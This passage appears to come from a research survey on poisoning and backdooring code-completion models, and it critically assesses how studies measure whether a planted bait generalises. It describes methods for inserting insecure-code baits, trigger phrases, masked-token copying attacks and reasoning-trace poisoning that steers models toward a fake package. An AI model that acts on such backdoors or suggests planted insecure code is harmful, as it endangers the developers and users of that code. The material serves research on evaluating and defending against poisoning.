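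The model was CodeGen, an open code model from Salesforce, in a version with 350 million parameters. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned. They tried two attacks that show the model the complete bait. One replaces the secure call with the bait in ordinary code, while the other puts the same altered file inside a docstring, a block of text that documents a program and does not run. At ten samples, the attacks succeeded on 41.88% and 41.25% of prompts respectively, averaged over the four weaknesses and three stages of fine-tuning. At 50 samples, the rates were 56.88% and 54.58%. (A third attack, which hides part of the bait, did worse.)

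The averages cover 480 results, because each of the 160 prompts counts once at each of the three stages. The two rates at ten samples correspond to 201 and 198 successes. The test prompts ended in ordinary code, so the model had to reproduce in working code a bait it had learned from documentation text. It did this about as well as when it had learned the bait from code.

Some of these successes would have occurred without poisoning. Before fine-tuning, the model, when sampled ten times, produced the bait for 12.5% of the path traversal prompts, where a web application might serve files from outside the intended folder. It did so for 2.5% of the prompts about database queries and for none in the other two groups. The average across the four groups is 3.75%, so poisoning probably accounts for about 38 of the 42 percentage points. A model with 2.7 billion parameters was slightly less susceptible,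 at 35.42% and 34.58%.

Aghakhani and colleagues divided their data by repository into three parts, but took the base files and the test files from the same part. They kept the individual files separate and had removed exact duplicates. A test file could still come from the same repository as a base file, so this is not the strong test in the fourth row of the table of levels.

This matters more when there are fewer suitable files. Path traversal had only 88, and 40 of them were used in the test. If those 40 were chosen at random, any other suitable file from a base file's repository had a 40 in 87 (46%) chance of being tested. Cross-site scripting, where a web page runs an outsider's script, had 1,345 suitable files, so the chance was 3%.

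The attacks worked especially well on path traversal, well on unsafe data loading and poorly on cross-site scripting. Aghakhani and colleagues suggest that a bait is easier to plant if it is already common in public code. They found the path traversal bait 504 times in their repositories, the data loading bait 87 times and the cross-site scripting bait only seven times. This explanation is more convincing than overlap, which could account for the path traversal and cross-site scripting results, but data loading had 862 suitable files and little room for overlap.

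Later studies kept this weakness. Rubel and colleagues also split their data by repository and then took base files and test files from the same part. The three parts used by Yan and colleagues contain almost exactly 40%, 40% and 20% of the files. Splitting by whole repositories would be unlikely to give such exact proportions, so the split was probably by file. In that case, even the clean training data could include files from the same repositories as the test files. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of how to trace insecure completions back to the poisoned files that caused them, also takes poisoned examples and test files from the same part of its data.

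To keep test files from sharing a repository with base files, a tester can assign whole repositories to either the attacker or the test before searching for suitable files. If this leaves too few test files, the tester can at least report the success rate separately for files that share a repository with a base file and files that don't.

### The same prompt with and without the attacker's text

A high success rate shows that the bait appears in unseen files, but not what caused it to appear. Yan and colleagues therefore used pairs of prompts when they evaluated CodeBreaker, an attack in which a language model rewrites the bait to look harmless. They cut off 40 files before the secure call and made two prompts from each, one unchanged and one with the attacker's text added at the start of the function. The model completed each prompt ten times, giving 400 completions with the text and 400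 without it.

The added text is a targeting feature. The figures below are for cross-site scripting after one pass over the fine-tuning data, using an undisguised version of the bait. Each figure is the highest count among three temperatures, as in the earlier protocol.

| Added text | Prompts with at least one insecure completion, out of 40 | Insecure completions, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| A comment | 22 with the text, 3 without | 154 with the text, 3 without |
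| An arbitrary import | 21 with the text, 14 without | 149 with the text, 78 without |
| A common import from the web library Flask | 32 with the text, 13 without | 174 with the text, 31 without |

The comment gave the attacker much better control than either import, but this is clear only when the unchanged prompts are counted too. On prompts with the trigger text, the Flask import ranked first, and the comment and the arbitrary import did about equally well. CodeBreaker's disguised bait showed a similar pattern. One version, again with the comment, led to insecure code for 25 prompts with the trigger text and one without it.

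Yan and colleagues suggest that imports resemble ordinary code, so the model has more trouble treating them as a special signal. The Flask result may also have arisen because the model was responding to similar imports already present in the supposedly unchanged prompts. In the data that Aghakhani and colleagues collected, 98% of the files suitable for this bait already contained an import from Flask with the word "render" in it, so many of those prompts probably had nearly the same import at the top. This can't explain the result for the arbitrary import, which should have been absent from almost all of the files.

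Yan and colleagues also repeated the attack without any added text, leaving only the natural context to trigger the bait. Three disguised versions of the bait succeeded on 38% to 41% of prompts at 50 samples, averaged over three passes. The model therefore generalised without a fixed trigger phrase.

When researchers do add text, they usually put it in a convenient place. Rubel and colleagues inserted licence notices and other text within 150 lines above the point of completion. Real notices are at the top of the file, which may fall outside a 2,048-token context window. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that their positions may be unrealistic. The targeted tests of 2020 left the victim's features in their original places and inserted the trigger line at a random point, often much further away than the one to five lines used in the poisoned files. Those tests therefore had natural features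 but artificial trigger contexts, and the later ones had the reverse. Apart from the three case studies, none of these targeted tests combined natural features with natural trigger contexts.

The added text is also identical in training and testing, so these experiments test new files but not new wording. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested new wording, although not for code completion. The trigger was a citation of one section of a numbered internet standard. The 42 test phrases included citations of other standards and sections, changes in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and citations with one part missing. The researchers expected the model to learn the general form of a citation, but found that it learned something narrower. A study of code completion could combine the two methods by putting each variant into the same held-out files.

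### Two ways to count success

Completions vary from one attempt to the next, so a success rate depends on the counting rule. Rubel and colleagues report two rates. For a set of *N* prompts with ten completions each, let *b* be the number of insecure completions for a given prompt. Then

share of prompts = (number of prompts with *b* ≥ 1) / *N*

share of completions = (sum of *b* over all prompts) / (10*N*).

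Suppose a model completes three prompts ten times each, and 0, 1 and 9 of the completions are insecure. Two of the three prompts (67%) have at least one insecure completion, but only 10 of the 30 completions (33%) are insecure. The share of completions is closer to the experience of a programmer who sees one suggestion at a time, while the share of prompts suits an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts.

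The first rate can be high even when insecure completions are rare, as under the rule Hu and colleagues used, which requires only one hit in 32 tries. Comparing an attack's success rate over ten or 50 samples with a top-1 rate from 2020 would therefore be misleading even if the models were the same.

Comparing the two rates shows how evenly an attack generalises. With the added comment, Yan and colleagues found insecure code in 154 of 400 completions, or 38.5%. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, 99% of them would have produced at least one insecure completion. Only 22 of the 40 prompts did, and those 22 averaged about seven insecure completions each. The attack worked well in about half the files and not at all in the rest, so something in the surrounding code must have made a large difference. The overall rate doesn't show this variation, so testers who want to know why an attack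 fails in some files should publish the count for every prompt.

### The paired test

Rubel and colleagues used McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, to check whether the added text made a difference. They made two prompts from each of 120 files (91 for one weakness), one with the text and one without. The test counts only the pairs in which one prompt succeeds and the other fails, because the remaining pairs provide no evidence about the text's effect. If the text has no effect, either prompt in a counted pair is equally likely to be the one that succeeds.

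The test result can depend on how the outcomes pair up by file, which can't be determined from the published totals. In the experiment with the arbitrary import, 21 of 40 prompts succeeded with the text and 14 without it. If all 14 files that succeeded without the text also succeeded with it, seven pairs changed in the attacker's favour and none changed the other way. The exact test then gives a p-value of 0.016, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the text had no effect. If no file succeeded both times, 21 pairs changed in the attacker's favour and 14 changed the other way, and the p-value is 0.31.

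McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per prompt, but Rubel and colleagues had ten completions for each, so they reduced the ten to a single result in two ways. In the lenient version, a prompt counts as insecure if at least one completion is insecure. In the strict version, a prompt without the text counts as insecure if at least two completions are insecure, but a prompt with the text needs at least seven. The strict version is therefore hard for an attack to pass. If a file yields three insecure completions without the text and six with it, the pair counts against the attack, even though the text doubled the number of insecure completions.

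The two versions often give different results for weaker attacks. One experiment used a 2-billion-parameter model and the unsafe data loading bait, and the poisoned files concealed part of the bait. The text raised the share of prompts with insecure completions from 15% to 38%, and the share of completions that were insecure from 3% to 14%. The p-value was below 0.01 in the lenient version and 0.39 in the strict one. The text increased insecure suggestions but did not produce them consistently.

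Rubel and colleagues ran the same pairs on a model fine-tuned only on clean data. For path traversal, this model produced the bait at least once for 18% of prompts without the licence text and 15% with it, so the text had no harmful effect on its own. This is a better baseline than the model without fine-tuning that Aghakhani and colleagues used, because fine-tuning can change how often a model writes insecure code, even on clean data.

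### What 40 prompts can show

Forty prompts are enough to detect a strong attack but not to measure it precisely. If a model produces the bait for 30 of 40 prompts, the observed rate is 75%. A common way to find the range of true rates that fit such a result is the Wilson interval. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

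If an attack succeeds on 30 of 40 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is about 60% to 86%. Two attacks with observed rates of 65% and 80% on separate sets of 40 prompts could easily be equally effective. With 120 prompts, the interval for an observed rate of 75% narrows to about 67% to 82%.

Sampling more completions per prompt does not solve the problem, because fifty attempts in one file show fairly precisely how a model behaves there but provide no information about other files. The interval also assumes that the prompts are independent, so it is too narrow if several come from one repository. It accounts only for the choice of test files, and a second model trained with different base files might have a different true rate.

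### From synthetic code to real code

*Poison with Style* includes the test files that differ most from the training files. Its poisoned examples were scripts written by a language model, and the targeting feature was a formatting style. For each weakness, the researchers tested the poisoned model on about 800 new synthetic scripts, on human-written scripts for related tasks, and on 1,000 human-written scripts of any kind. They generated one completion per prompt and counted it as a success if a code scanner found the weakness in it.

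For path traversal, the success rate fell from 87.6% on synthetic scripts to 64.8% on related human-written scripts and 29.8% on general ones. For SQL injection, in which an outsider's input changes a database query, it fell from 67.2% to 35.3% and then 1.0%. The rate for cross-site scripting changed much less, at 94.1%, 95.2% and 83.2%. Testing only on new synthetic scripts would not have revealed these differences.

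The last drop reflects both weaker recognition of the style and fewer opportunities to write vulnerable code. The researchers removed a random function from each general script and asked the model to write it, and many such functions don't need to open a file or query a database. The unpoisoned model's rate of path traversal weaknesses also fell across the same three groups, from 15.7% to 3.5% to 0.3%.

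A comparison with a fixed phrase helps to separate them. When the phrase was the targeting feature, the path traversal rates were 70.3%, 51.1% and 6.4%. The style had produced the weakness in 29.8% of the same general scripts, so at least 23% of them offered an opportunity that the model trained on the phrase missed. Its other failures may still reflect a lack of opportunity. The researchers attribute the difference to style running through the whole script, which makes it easier for the model to detect. Fixed text may therefore generalise less well to unfamiliar code than tests on familiar code suggest.

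The style-based model had an advantage because the researchers first fine-tuned it on about 100,000 human-written scripts to teach it the formatting styles. That step contributed little on the related scripts, where the path traversal rate without it was 62.1%. The experiment is model poisoning, with equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples in the final stage of training, so it does not show that planting a few files in a large corpus would generalise as well to unseen files.

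### Code the victim has not written yet

Almost no one has tested attacks on later versions of the target's code, though these are what a targeted attacker cares about. The only evidence is the brief manual check by Schuster and colleagues. Syros and colleagues tested coding agents on repositories outside the training tasks, but they inserted the trigger text themselves, so their test does not show whether a victim's future code would contain it.

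Public repositories keep a dated history of every change, so a tester can check whether an attack generalises to files written later. The tester chooses a cut-off date, extracts the targeting features and builds the poisoning set from the code as it stood then, and tests the model on files the developers added afterwards. The test should include only new files that naturally reach the trigger context. One project may have very few of these, so the tester will probably need to repeat the test across many projects.

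Two things can go wrong in the new files. The developers may have renamed a module or changed a licence line, so that the targeting feature is gone, or the feature may still be there in surroundings that the model no longer recognises. If *c* is the share of new files that keep the feature, *s* the success rate in those files and *u* the success rate in the others, then

overall success rate = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*u*.

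If 80% of new files keep the feature, and the attack succeeds in 70% of files with it and 2% of files without it, the overall success rate is about 56%. The overall rate alone doesn't show whether the attack became less effective because the target changed or because the model failed to generalise, so testers should report the share of files that keep the feature and the success rates with and without it.

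## Whether the model learns a rule that its poisoned files never state

A model that suggests the bait in an unseen file may only be repeating a line it memorised during training. Some researchers have ruled this out by omitting part of the bait from their poisoned files. The model then has to supply the missing part by applying a rule that the files illustrate but never state, such as "write the same word here as in that earlier line".

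### Copying a missing word from the victim's code

Aghakhani and colleagues built their third attack, TrojanPuzzle, on words that the bait shares with the victim's code. Their cross-site scripting bait contains the word "render", which also appears in the usual Flask import. In each poisoned file, they replaced "render" in both the import and the bait with the same random word, such as "Home" or "family". The word varies between files, so memorising any one word doesn't help. But a model that learns to copy the word from the import into the later call will produce the complete bait when the victim's import contains "render".

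With ten samples per prompt, the masked attack succeeded on an average of 20.42% of prompts, compared with about 41% for the attacks whose poisoned files contained the whole bait. With 50 samples, it reached 38.54%. The ten-sample average corresponds to 98 successes among 480 results, compared with about 18 expected from the model's success rates before fine-tuning. The poisoned files therefore had an effect, about half as large as when they contained the whole bait.

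A larger model was not clearly better at this. The success rate for the version with 2.7 billion parameters averaged 18.54%, falling from 26.88% after one pass over the training data to 15.0% after three. In a longer run with the smaller model and the path traversal bait, the success rate fell from 52.5% after two passes to 17.5% after ten, close to the model's 12.5% before any fine-tuning. The success rate of the attack that showed the whole bait in ordinary code fell less steeply, from 72.5% to 45%.

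Aghakhani and colleagues had expected the attacks to become more successful with more passes, because the model should fit the poisoned data more closely. For the masked attack, this closer fit may partly explain the decline. After several passes, a model can memorise which random word belongs to which file, which improves its predictions in training without helping it learn the copying rule. Memorisation can't be the full explanation, since the attack with nothing to copy also declined.

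These results do not prove that the model copied anything. The missing word in the path traversal bait was "send", from the Flask function `send_file`. The poisoned files never contained the full name, but ordinary public code does, and the model had learned from plenty of it. It could have learned the rest of the bait from the poisoned files and supplied "send" from its general knowledge of Flask.

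### Testing the copying directly

Rubel and colleagues poisoned models in a similar way, but took the missing token from a licence or copyright notice. To separate copying from general knowledge, they replaced that token in the test prompts with a random one. They counted a completion as correct only if it contained the bait with the same random token in the gap.

The correct answer was usually the name of a function that does not exist, so the models could not have produced it from knowledge of Flask. They would also almost never have guessed it from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The models usually copied the token when the notice was present, but 0% of their completions were correct when it was absent.

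| Bait and token in the notice | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, original token | 66% | 37% | 67% |
| Path traversal, random token | 62% | 73% | 76% |
| Too few hashing rounds, original token | 68% | 2% | 19% |
| Too few hashing rounds, random token | 58% | 70% | 75% |

*Share of completions with the expected token, when the notice was present.*

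Most of the random test tokens must also have been new to the models in this role. Each of the roughly 2,800 altered files had a randomly drawn token. If the researchers drew from a pool of 30,000, a given test token had about a 9% chance of having been drawn for at least one of them. The models had therefore learned to copy whatever stood in that position, including tokens that the poisoned files had never used there.

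The control also makes up for a flaw in the main test. About a tenth of the altered files still contained the original token, with random text attached to it. These files could have helped the models produce the real bait, but not a bait with an unrelated random token.

### When the model learns the rule but not the bait

The results for hashing rounds show that a bait's success rate can be misleading. The notice contained the year 2023, which the tokeniser splits into "20" and "23". The attack was supposed to make the model copy only the "20", giving a dangerously low number of rounds, but the larger models often wrote 2023 instead. Rubel and colleagues suspect that larger models tend to treat a number as a unit. This problem rarely arose in the control because nearly 94% of the random tokens were alphabetic.

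The 2-billion-parameter model copied the right token 70% of the time when that token was random, even though the attack's success rate was only 2%. In the path traversal test, the same model copied random tokens well but was less likely to write `send_file`. A failed attack can therefore mean that the model learned the relation but assigned a higher probability to a different output.

An SQL injection attack failed at all three model sizes. The smallest model's share of insecure completions was 4% without the licence and 6% with it, and the larger two stayed at 1%. The missing token was "ify", the end of the function name `mogrify`. The secure version calls the same function and differs only in how it passes the user's input, so a model could have copied "ify" and still written secure code.

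Rubel and colleagues did not run the random-token control for SQL because the attack had performed so badly. The control would have been especially informative here because it could have shown what the models failed to learn. If they had copied correctly, they would have learned the relation but not the insecure way of passing the input; otherwise, they would not have learned the relation at all.

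### A relation between different tokens

In a harder experiment, the token in the notice differed from the token in the bait, and the model had to learn to map the first to the second. The licence notice ended in "txt", and the path traversal bait needed "file". The poisoned files contained other pairs of tokens with roughly the same relation.

Rubel and colleagues defined the relation with the model's token embeddings. If φ(*t*) is the embedding of token *t*, the step from the original token to the bait token is

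*d* = φ(bait token) − φ(original token).

Any other token *t* is then paired with

*M*(*t*) = the token whose embedding is nearest to φ(*t*) + *d*.

Embeddings are spread very thinly through their space, so in the full 1,024 dimensions nearly every token was paired with "file". The rule would have become "always write 'file'", leaving the model nothing to infer. The researchers therefore compressed the embeddings to 50 dimensions, which gave a wider range of pairs.

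| Bait | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 7% to 64% | 7% to 77% | 6% to 73% |
| ECB encryption mode | 5% to 57% | 9% to 69% | 12% to 13% |
| Unsafe data loading | 5% to 41% | 3% to 14% | 1% to 12% |
| Missing certificate check | 5% to 17% | 4% to 15% | 11% to 22% |
| Too few hashing rounds | 1% to 1% | 1% to 1% | 1% to 0% |
| Template rendering (cross-site scripting) | 1% to 1% | 0% to 1% | 0% to 0% |

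*Share of insecure completions without and with the licence notice.*

Only path traversal worked well at every size. Rubel and colleagues think the baits for template rendering and certificate checks were hard to plant because they are rare ways of doing common tasks. This matches what Aghakhani and colleagues found for template rendering. With hashing rounds, many of the closest pairs consisted of numbers, which the researchers did not use. They chose less accurate pairs, so the files illustrated a less regular relation.

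The path traversal results do not establish that the models learned the step *d*, because the researchers reported no equivalent of the random-token control for this experiment. They normally kept at most 500 pairs, so with 2,800 altered files each pair would have appeared five or six times on average. A model could have memorised some of those pairs and filled the gap after "txt" with `send_file` because it had already learned that function.

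Two details make this explanation hard to dismiss. The attack became less effective when the researchers kept more dimensions and had fewer pairs, and they suggest that the model could then overfit to the few that remained. They also calculated every pair from the smallest model's embeddings, but path traversal worked slightly better in the larger models. The three models may have similar embeddings, as Rubel and colleagues suspect, or the larger models may not have relied on *d* at all. Testing whether the model can complete pairs withheld from the poisoned files would help to settle this.

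### Copying by position

Rubel and colleagues also tested a rule that required counting. A comment contained two numbers, and the second gave the position of a word in a list of random words further down. The model had to write that word after a dot. Poisoned files made up 10% of the training data, five times the share in the other experiments.

The share of correct completions depended mainly on the length of the list. With 3 to 5 words, it was 47% for the smallest model, 93% for the middle one and 87% for the largest. It was between 16% and 23% with 6 to 10 words, and between 7% and 9% with 10 to 15 words.

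A model that ignored the numbers and picked a word from the list at random would be right about 26%, 13% and 8% of the time respectively. The results for the longest lists are therefore no better than random picking, though far above the 0% without the comment. The models could follow the complete rule only when the list was short. They may have learned that the answer was somewhere in the list without learning to count to it in longer lists.

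### From documentation to working code

The model also has to generalise when the bait appears whole but in a different kind of text, as in the docstring attack by Aghakhani and colleagues. With the larger model, that attack scored 44.38% after the first pass, slightly higher than the 40.63% for the attack in ordinary code.

Moving from docstrings to working code is a fairly small step. The researchers put the whole poisoned file inside the docstring because they expected that a bait on its own would teach the model to suggest the bait only in docstrings. The model therefore saw the same sequence of code as in the ordinary attack, with quotation marks around it. The result shows that the model can apply what it learned outside docstrings, but it does not show that the model can turn a description of insecure code into the code itself. The masked attack also used docstrings, so its successes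 required the model both to complete the bait and to carry it over into working code.

### Web scraping without web-scraping questions

In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) tested much broader generalisation in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They altered the written reasoning in 200 of the 20,000 programming examples in the training set, but kept the final answers correct. None of those 200 questions was about web scraping (collecting data from websites automatically). When the researchers later asked for web-scraping code, the model still imported an unverified package called `bs5` instead of the genuine `bs4` in 98% of cases.

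The poisoned examples may well have stated this rule in their altered reasoning. Chaudhari and colleagues first had a model write solutions to web-scraping requests using the wrong package, then merged this material into the reasoning for the unrelated problems. The questions and answers excluded web scraping, but the reasoning between them probably included it, along with the wrong package.

A related experiment used such mergers to try to make a model recommend a particular VPN, a service for private internet connections, by altering its reasoning about organic chemistry. In the middle of a chemistry problem, one published example compares the careful choice of reagents with the need to protect research data online. The merging model's instructions required it to include the VPN's name. The trained model recommended that VPN in answer to 69% of questions about online privacy.

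The model had seen the bait in reasoning about other problems, and it generalised by using the bait in final answers to a kind of question that the altered examples did not include. But it could have memorised the package name together with the surrounding text about web scraping, so the experiment does not belong with those in which part of the bait was missing.

The code experiment also has fewer controls than the others. In an experiment meant to promote a fictional chemistry textbook, Chaudhari and colleagues averaged three training runs and found success rates of 79% on the intended questions and 0% on unrelated ones. The original model never mentioned the book. For the code experiment, they report only the 98% success rate. If this comes from 100 questions, as their general method implies, the 95% Wilson interval is about 93% to 99%.

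A clean model has hardly any reason to import `bs5`, so the lack of a rate for one matters little. The lack of other programming tasks matters more, because without them readers cannot tell whether the model connected the package only with web scraping or would also use it in, say, a program that reads web pages saved on disk.

Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), in *AKRASIA*, backdoored six recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by altering the prompt, without poisoning any training data. Average success rates reached up to 99.34%. The prompt contained worked examples with and without the trigger and also explained in words what the model should do. The attack therefore shows how well these models follow a rule given in the prompt, but it is not evidence about whether they infer rules from poisoned files.

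### Dead code drawn from a grammar

In the experiments with missing tokens, the bait varied along with the targeting feature. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi studied models that predict a method's name from its body. They kept the desired output fixed and varied only the trigger, which was dead code drawn from a grammar. They expected this trigger to be harder to plant than a fixed piece of dead code but found it "almost as effective".

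A model can respond to varied pieces without learning the grammar. The example grammar in the study has two control keywords, 101 numbers and four messages, so it can generate only 808 pieces. If 5,000 poisoned examples each contain one of these pieces, the chance that a given piece never appears is (807/808)^5000, or about 1 in 500. The model would therefore almost certainly have already seen a test piece drawn from the same grammar. Every piece also contains a call to the random-number function and a print statement, and the model might respond to that combination alone.

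*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) still includes grammar-based triggers among its five kinds of trigger for code models, with a choice of five mathematical functions in the condition. This adds variety, but if the training and test triggers are both drawn at random, it would still be unclear whether the model has learned the general form. A tester could find out by using only triggers with `if` in the poisoned examples and only triggers with `while` in the test.

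Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also studied another kind of unstated rule, which they call a dynamic target. The attacker wants the model's normal prediction with a small change. For example, a model that describes methods in words might add the false claim that a method is thread-safe, meaning that several parts of a program can use it at once, and then give its usual description. Descriptions differ from method to method, so the model must combine the change with predictions that the poisoned examples do not contain. The researchers report that their backdoors were easy to implant.

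### What this implies for a name in copied lines

The random-token control is the best evidence that a code model can learn a relation and not just exact text. It does not show that a model poisoned with lines copied from vj4 has learned the name `vj4`, because the poisoned files in the two cases vary in different ways.

| Experiment | Same in the poisoned files | Varied in the poisoned files | New in the test |
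|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a missing token | The text around the gap | The token in the gap | The file, and usually the token |
| Dead code from a grammar | The general form and some tokens | Keyword, number and message | The file, but probably not the piece of dead code |
| Name feature in copied lines | The name | The rest of the line, if the copied lines differ | The rest of the line, in the victim's later files |

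In the copying experiment, the model recognised a notice it had seen many times in training and copied a new token from it. To recognise a name, it would have to find a familiar token in a line it had never seen. Rubel and colleagues did not reword the notice in their tests, so even the copying rule may depend on the exact wording around the token.

The two kinds of rule also differ in how much they lower the model's penalty during training. The penalty for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the missing token is drawn at random from 30,000, a model that does not copy has an average penalty of at least about 10.3, the value at *p* = 1/30,000, while perfect copying reduces it to zero. Since Rubel and colleagues trained for only one pass, memorising the token in one file did not help with the next, and training pushed the model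 strongly towards learning the rule.

When the poisoned files contain copied lines and a fixed bait, a model can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the lines, so it gains little by learning the name. Success at copying is therefore weak evidence of what a model will learn here, because it shows only what a model can learn when memorisation fails.

A model trained on only one fixed phrase may still generalise from it, but not necessarily from the part the attacker intended. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained small models to label malicious prompts as harmless when the prompts began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters then did the same for other RFC references 96% of the time, but for similar citations of other standards only 17% of the time. It had apparently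 learned to respond to "RFC", much as an attacker would hope a code model learns to respond to `vj4`.

A Llama model with one billion parameters learned a different rule from the same phrase. It responded to 90% of prompts that began with the lowercase word "per", whatever came next, and to 5% of prompts that began differently. When Lelle used a longer phrase made of common English words, the Qwen model learned a combination of several words instead of one. These models were classifiers. In an attack on a code model, the secure examples should discourage the model from responding to a word as common as `from`. Still, only tests with new phrases revealed that the Qwen and Llama models had learned different rules from the same trigger phrase.

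## How the number and variety of poisoned files matter

The number and variety of poisoned examples partly determine whether a model memorises them or learns something it can apply elsewhere. Papers often report only the poisoned share of the training data, without the number of poisoned files or the number of base files used to make them. All three can vary separately. Aghakhani and colleagues, for example, planted 160 poisoned files, or 0.2% of their training set, made from only ten base files.

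They made 16 files from each base file because their masked attack needed many versions of the same code with different words in the gap. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the other two attacks 16 identical copies of each file. They say that a real attacker might do better with more base files than with copies.

### The same files in a larger training set

Aghakhani and colleagues kept the 160 poisoned files, which made up 0.2% of the training set, and added clean ones. They doubled the set to 160,000 files (0.1% poisoned) for all four baits and tripled it to 240,000 (0.067% poisoned) for path traversal.

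| Attack | Four baits, 80,000 files | Four baits, 160,000 files | Path traversal, 80,000 files | Path traversal, 240,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bait in ordinary code | 41.88% | 36.25% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Whole bait in a docstring | 41.25% | 34.79% | 80% | 80% |
| Part of the bait masked | 20.42% | 20.0% | 55% | 55% |

*Share of prompts with the bait in at least one of ten completions. The figures for four baits are averages over three passes through the data; those for path traversal are the best of the three passes.*

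For path traversal, tripling the training set changed the result for at most one of the 40 held-out prompts. The averages for the two attacks that show the whole bait each fell by about six percentage points when the training set doubled, although the researchers call the averages similar. With so few prompts, the drop could be chance or a small effect of dilution.

Most of the added files were unrelated to the bait. Only clean files that contain the secure call compete with the poisoned ones. For path traversal, the 88 such files came from a part of the data that, judging by its size, held roughly 230,000 files. At that rate, 80,000 clean files would include about 30 with the secure call and 240,000 would include about 90, still fewer than the 160 poisoned files. For cross-site scripting, the secure call was much more common, and 80,000 files would include about 460 examples. This may be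 another reason why that bait was hard to plant, besides its rarity in public code. It can't be the only reason, because unsafe data loading also had more secure examples than poisoned files, and the attack still worked well there.

The number of training steps that included poisoned files also stayed nearly the same. The model updated its weights after every batch of 96 files. If the files were shuffled, about 146 updates per pass would have included a poisoned file with the smallest training set and about 155 with the largest, which only added more clean updates between the poisoned ones.

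### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale, training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on amounts of text that grew with model size. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. They trained 72 models in total, three for each combination of settings.

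The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have had to plant over 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest.

Each of these documents combined the opening of a randomly chosen text with newly generated gibberish, so the poisoning set was small but varied. The result therefore does not show that repeating a few documents to reach 250 would work.

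Producing gibberish is also a much easier task than code completion, because the model does not have to recognise a trigger context or write working code around a bait. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour such as backdooring code. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas vulnerable code can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning.

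In a smaller experiment with the language-switching attack, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. But when each batch contained more poisoned samples, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to update its weights on poisoned data a certain number of times, and that several poisoned samples in one batch have less effect than the same samples spread across batches.

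They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data, which consisted of harmless requests, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. However, the training set also included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and the researchers always used as many of these as poisoned examples, so the most relevant clean examples never outnumbered the poisoned ones.

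### When clean data strengthens the attack

More clean data can even make an attack work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, told to answer only in German, had written the lists in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

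Longer training does not explain this, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. The kind of clean data also mattered, because the rate was again 0% when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. The poisoned examples always combine the task (continuing a list) with the trigger (the name), so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists without the name settle the question. If *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*𝒸 the number of clean ones, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary questions containing the trigger is

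*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*𝒸)).

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to change what the student associates with the task and with the trigger, respectively. The researchers use illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With these values, *L* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. With the same clean examples but only 500 poisoned ones, *L* is 25%. In this model, clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. In the experiment, too, the student needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the behaviour at all.

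Code poisoning differs because the poisoned files show the bait in the same trigger context where the attacker wants it to appear. In a more similar experiment from the same paper, the researchers added a white patch to images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The patch almost always made the model classify new images of those digits as 7, with or without extra clean data. Adding clean images of the same digits mattered only for the patch's effect on other digits, where it raised the success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. An attack on code completion should therefore not need extra clean files to work in its own trigger context.

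### When there are too few poisoned files

Rubel and colleagues kept the clean data fixed and varied the number of poisoned files, so the number of poisoned files and their share of the data rose together. They tested this on their smallest model with the copying attack, in which the model takes a missing token from a licence or copyright notice. The lowest share was about 280 altered files and the highest about 2,800, all made from 40 base files per bait.

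| Poisoned share | Path traversal, without and with the notice | Too few hashing rounds, without and with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% and 3% | 0% and 0% |
| 0.2% | 12% and 13% | 1% and 32% |
| 1% | 7% and 64% | 0% and 65% |
| 2% | 5% and 66% | 0% and 68% |

*Share of completions that contained the bait.*

At 0.2%, the poisoned files made the model suggest the path traversal bait more often, whether or not the notice was present. With five times as many files, the model learned to link the bait to the notice, and the bait became less common without it. A small poisoning set may therefore cause leakage before it gives the attacker any control over when the bait appears. Doubling the number of files from there added almost nothing, perhaps because the extra files were more versions of the same 40.

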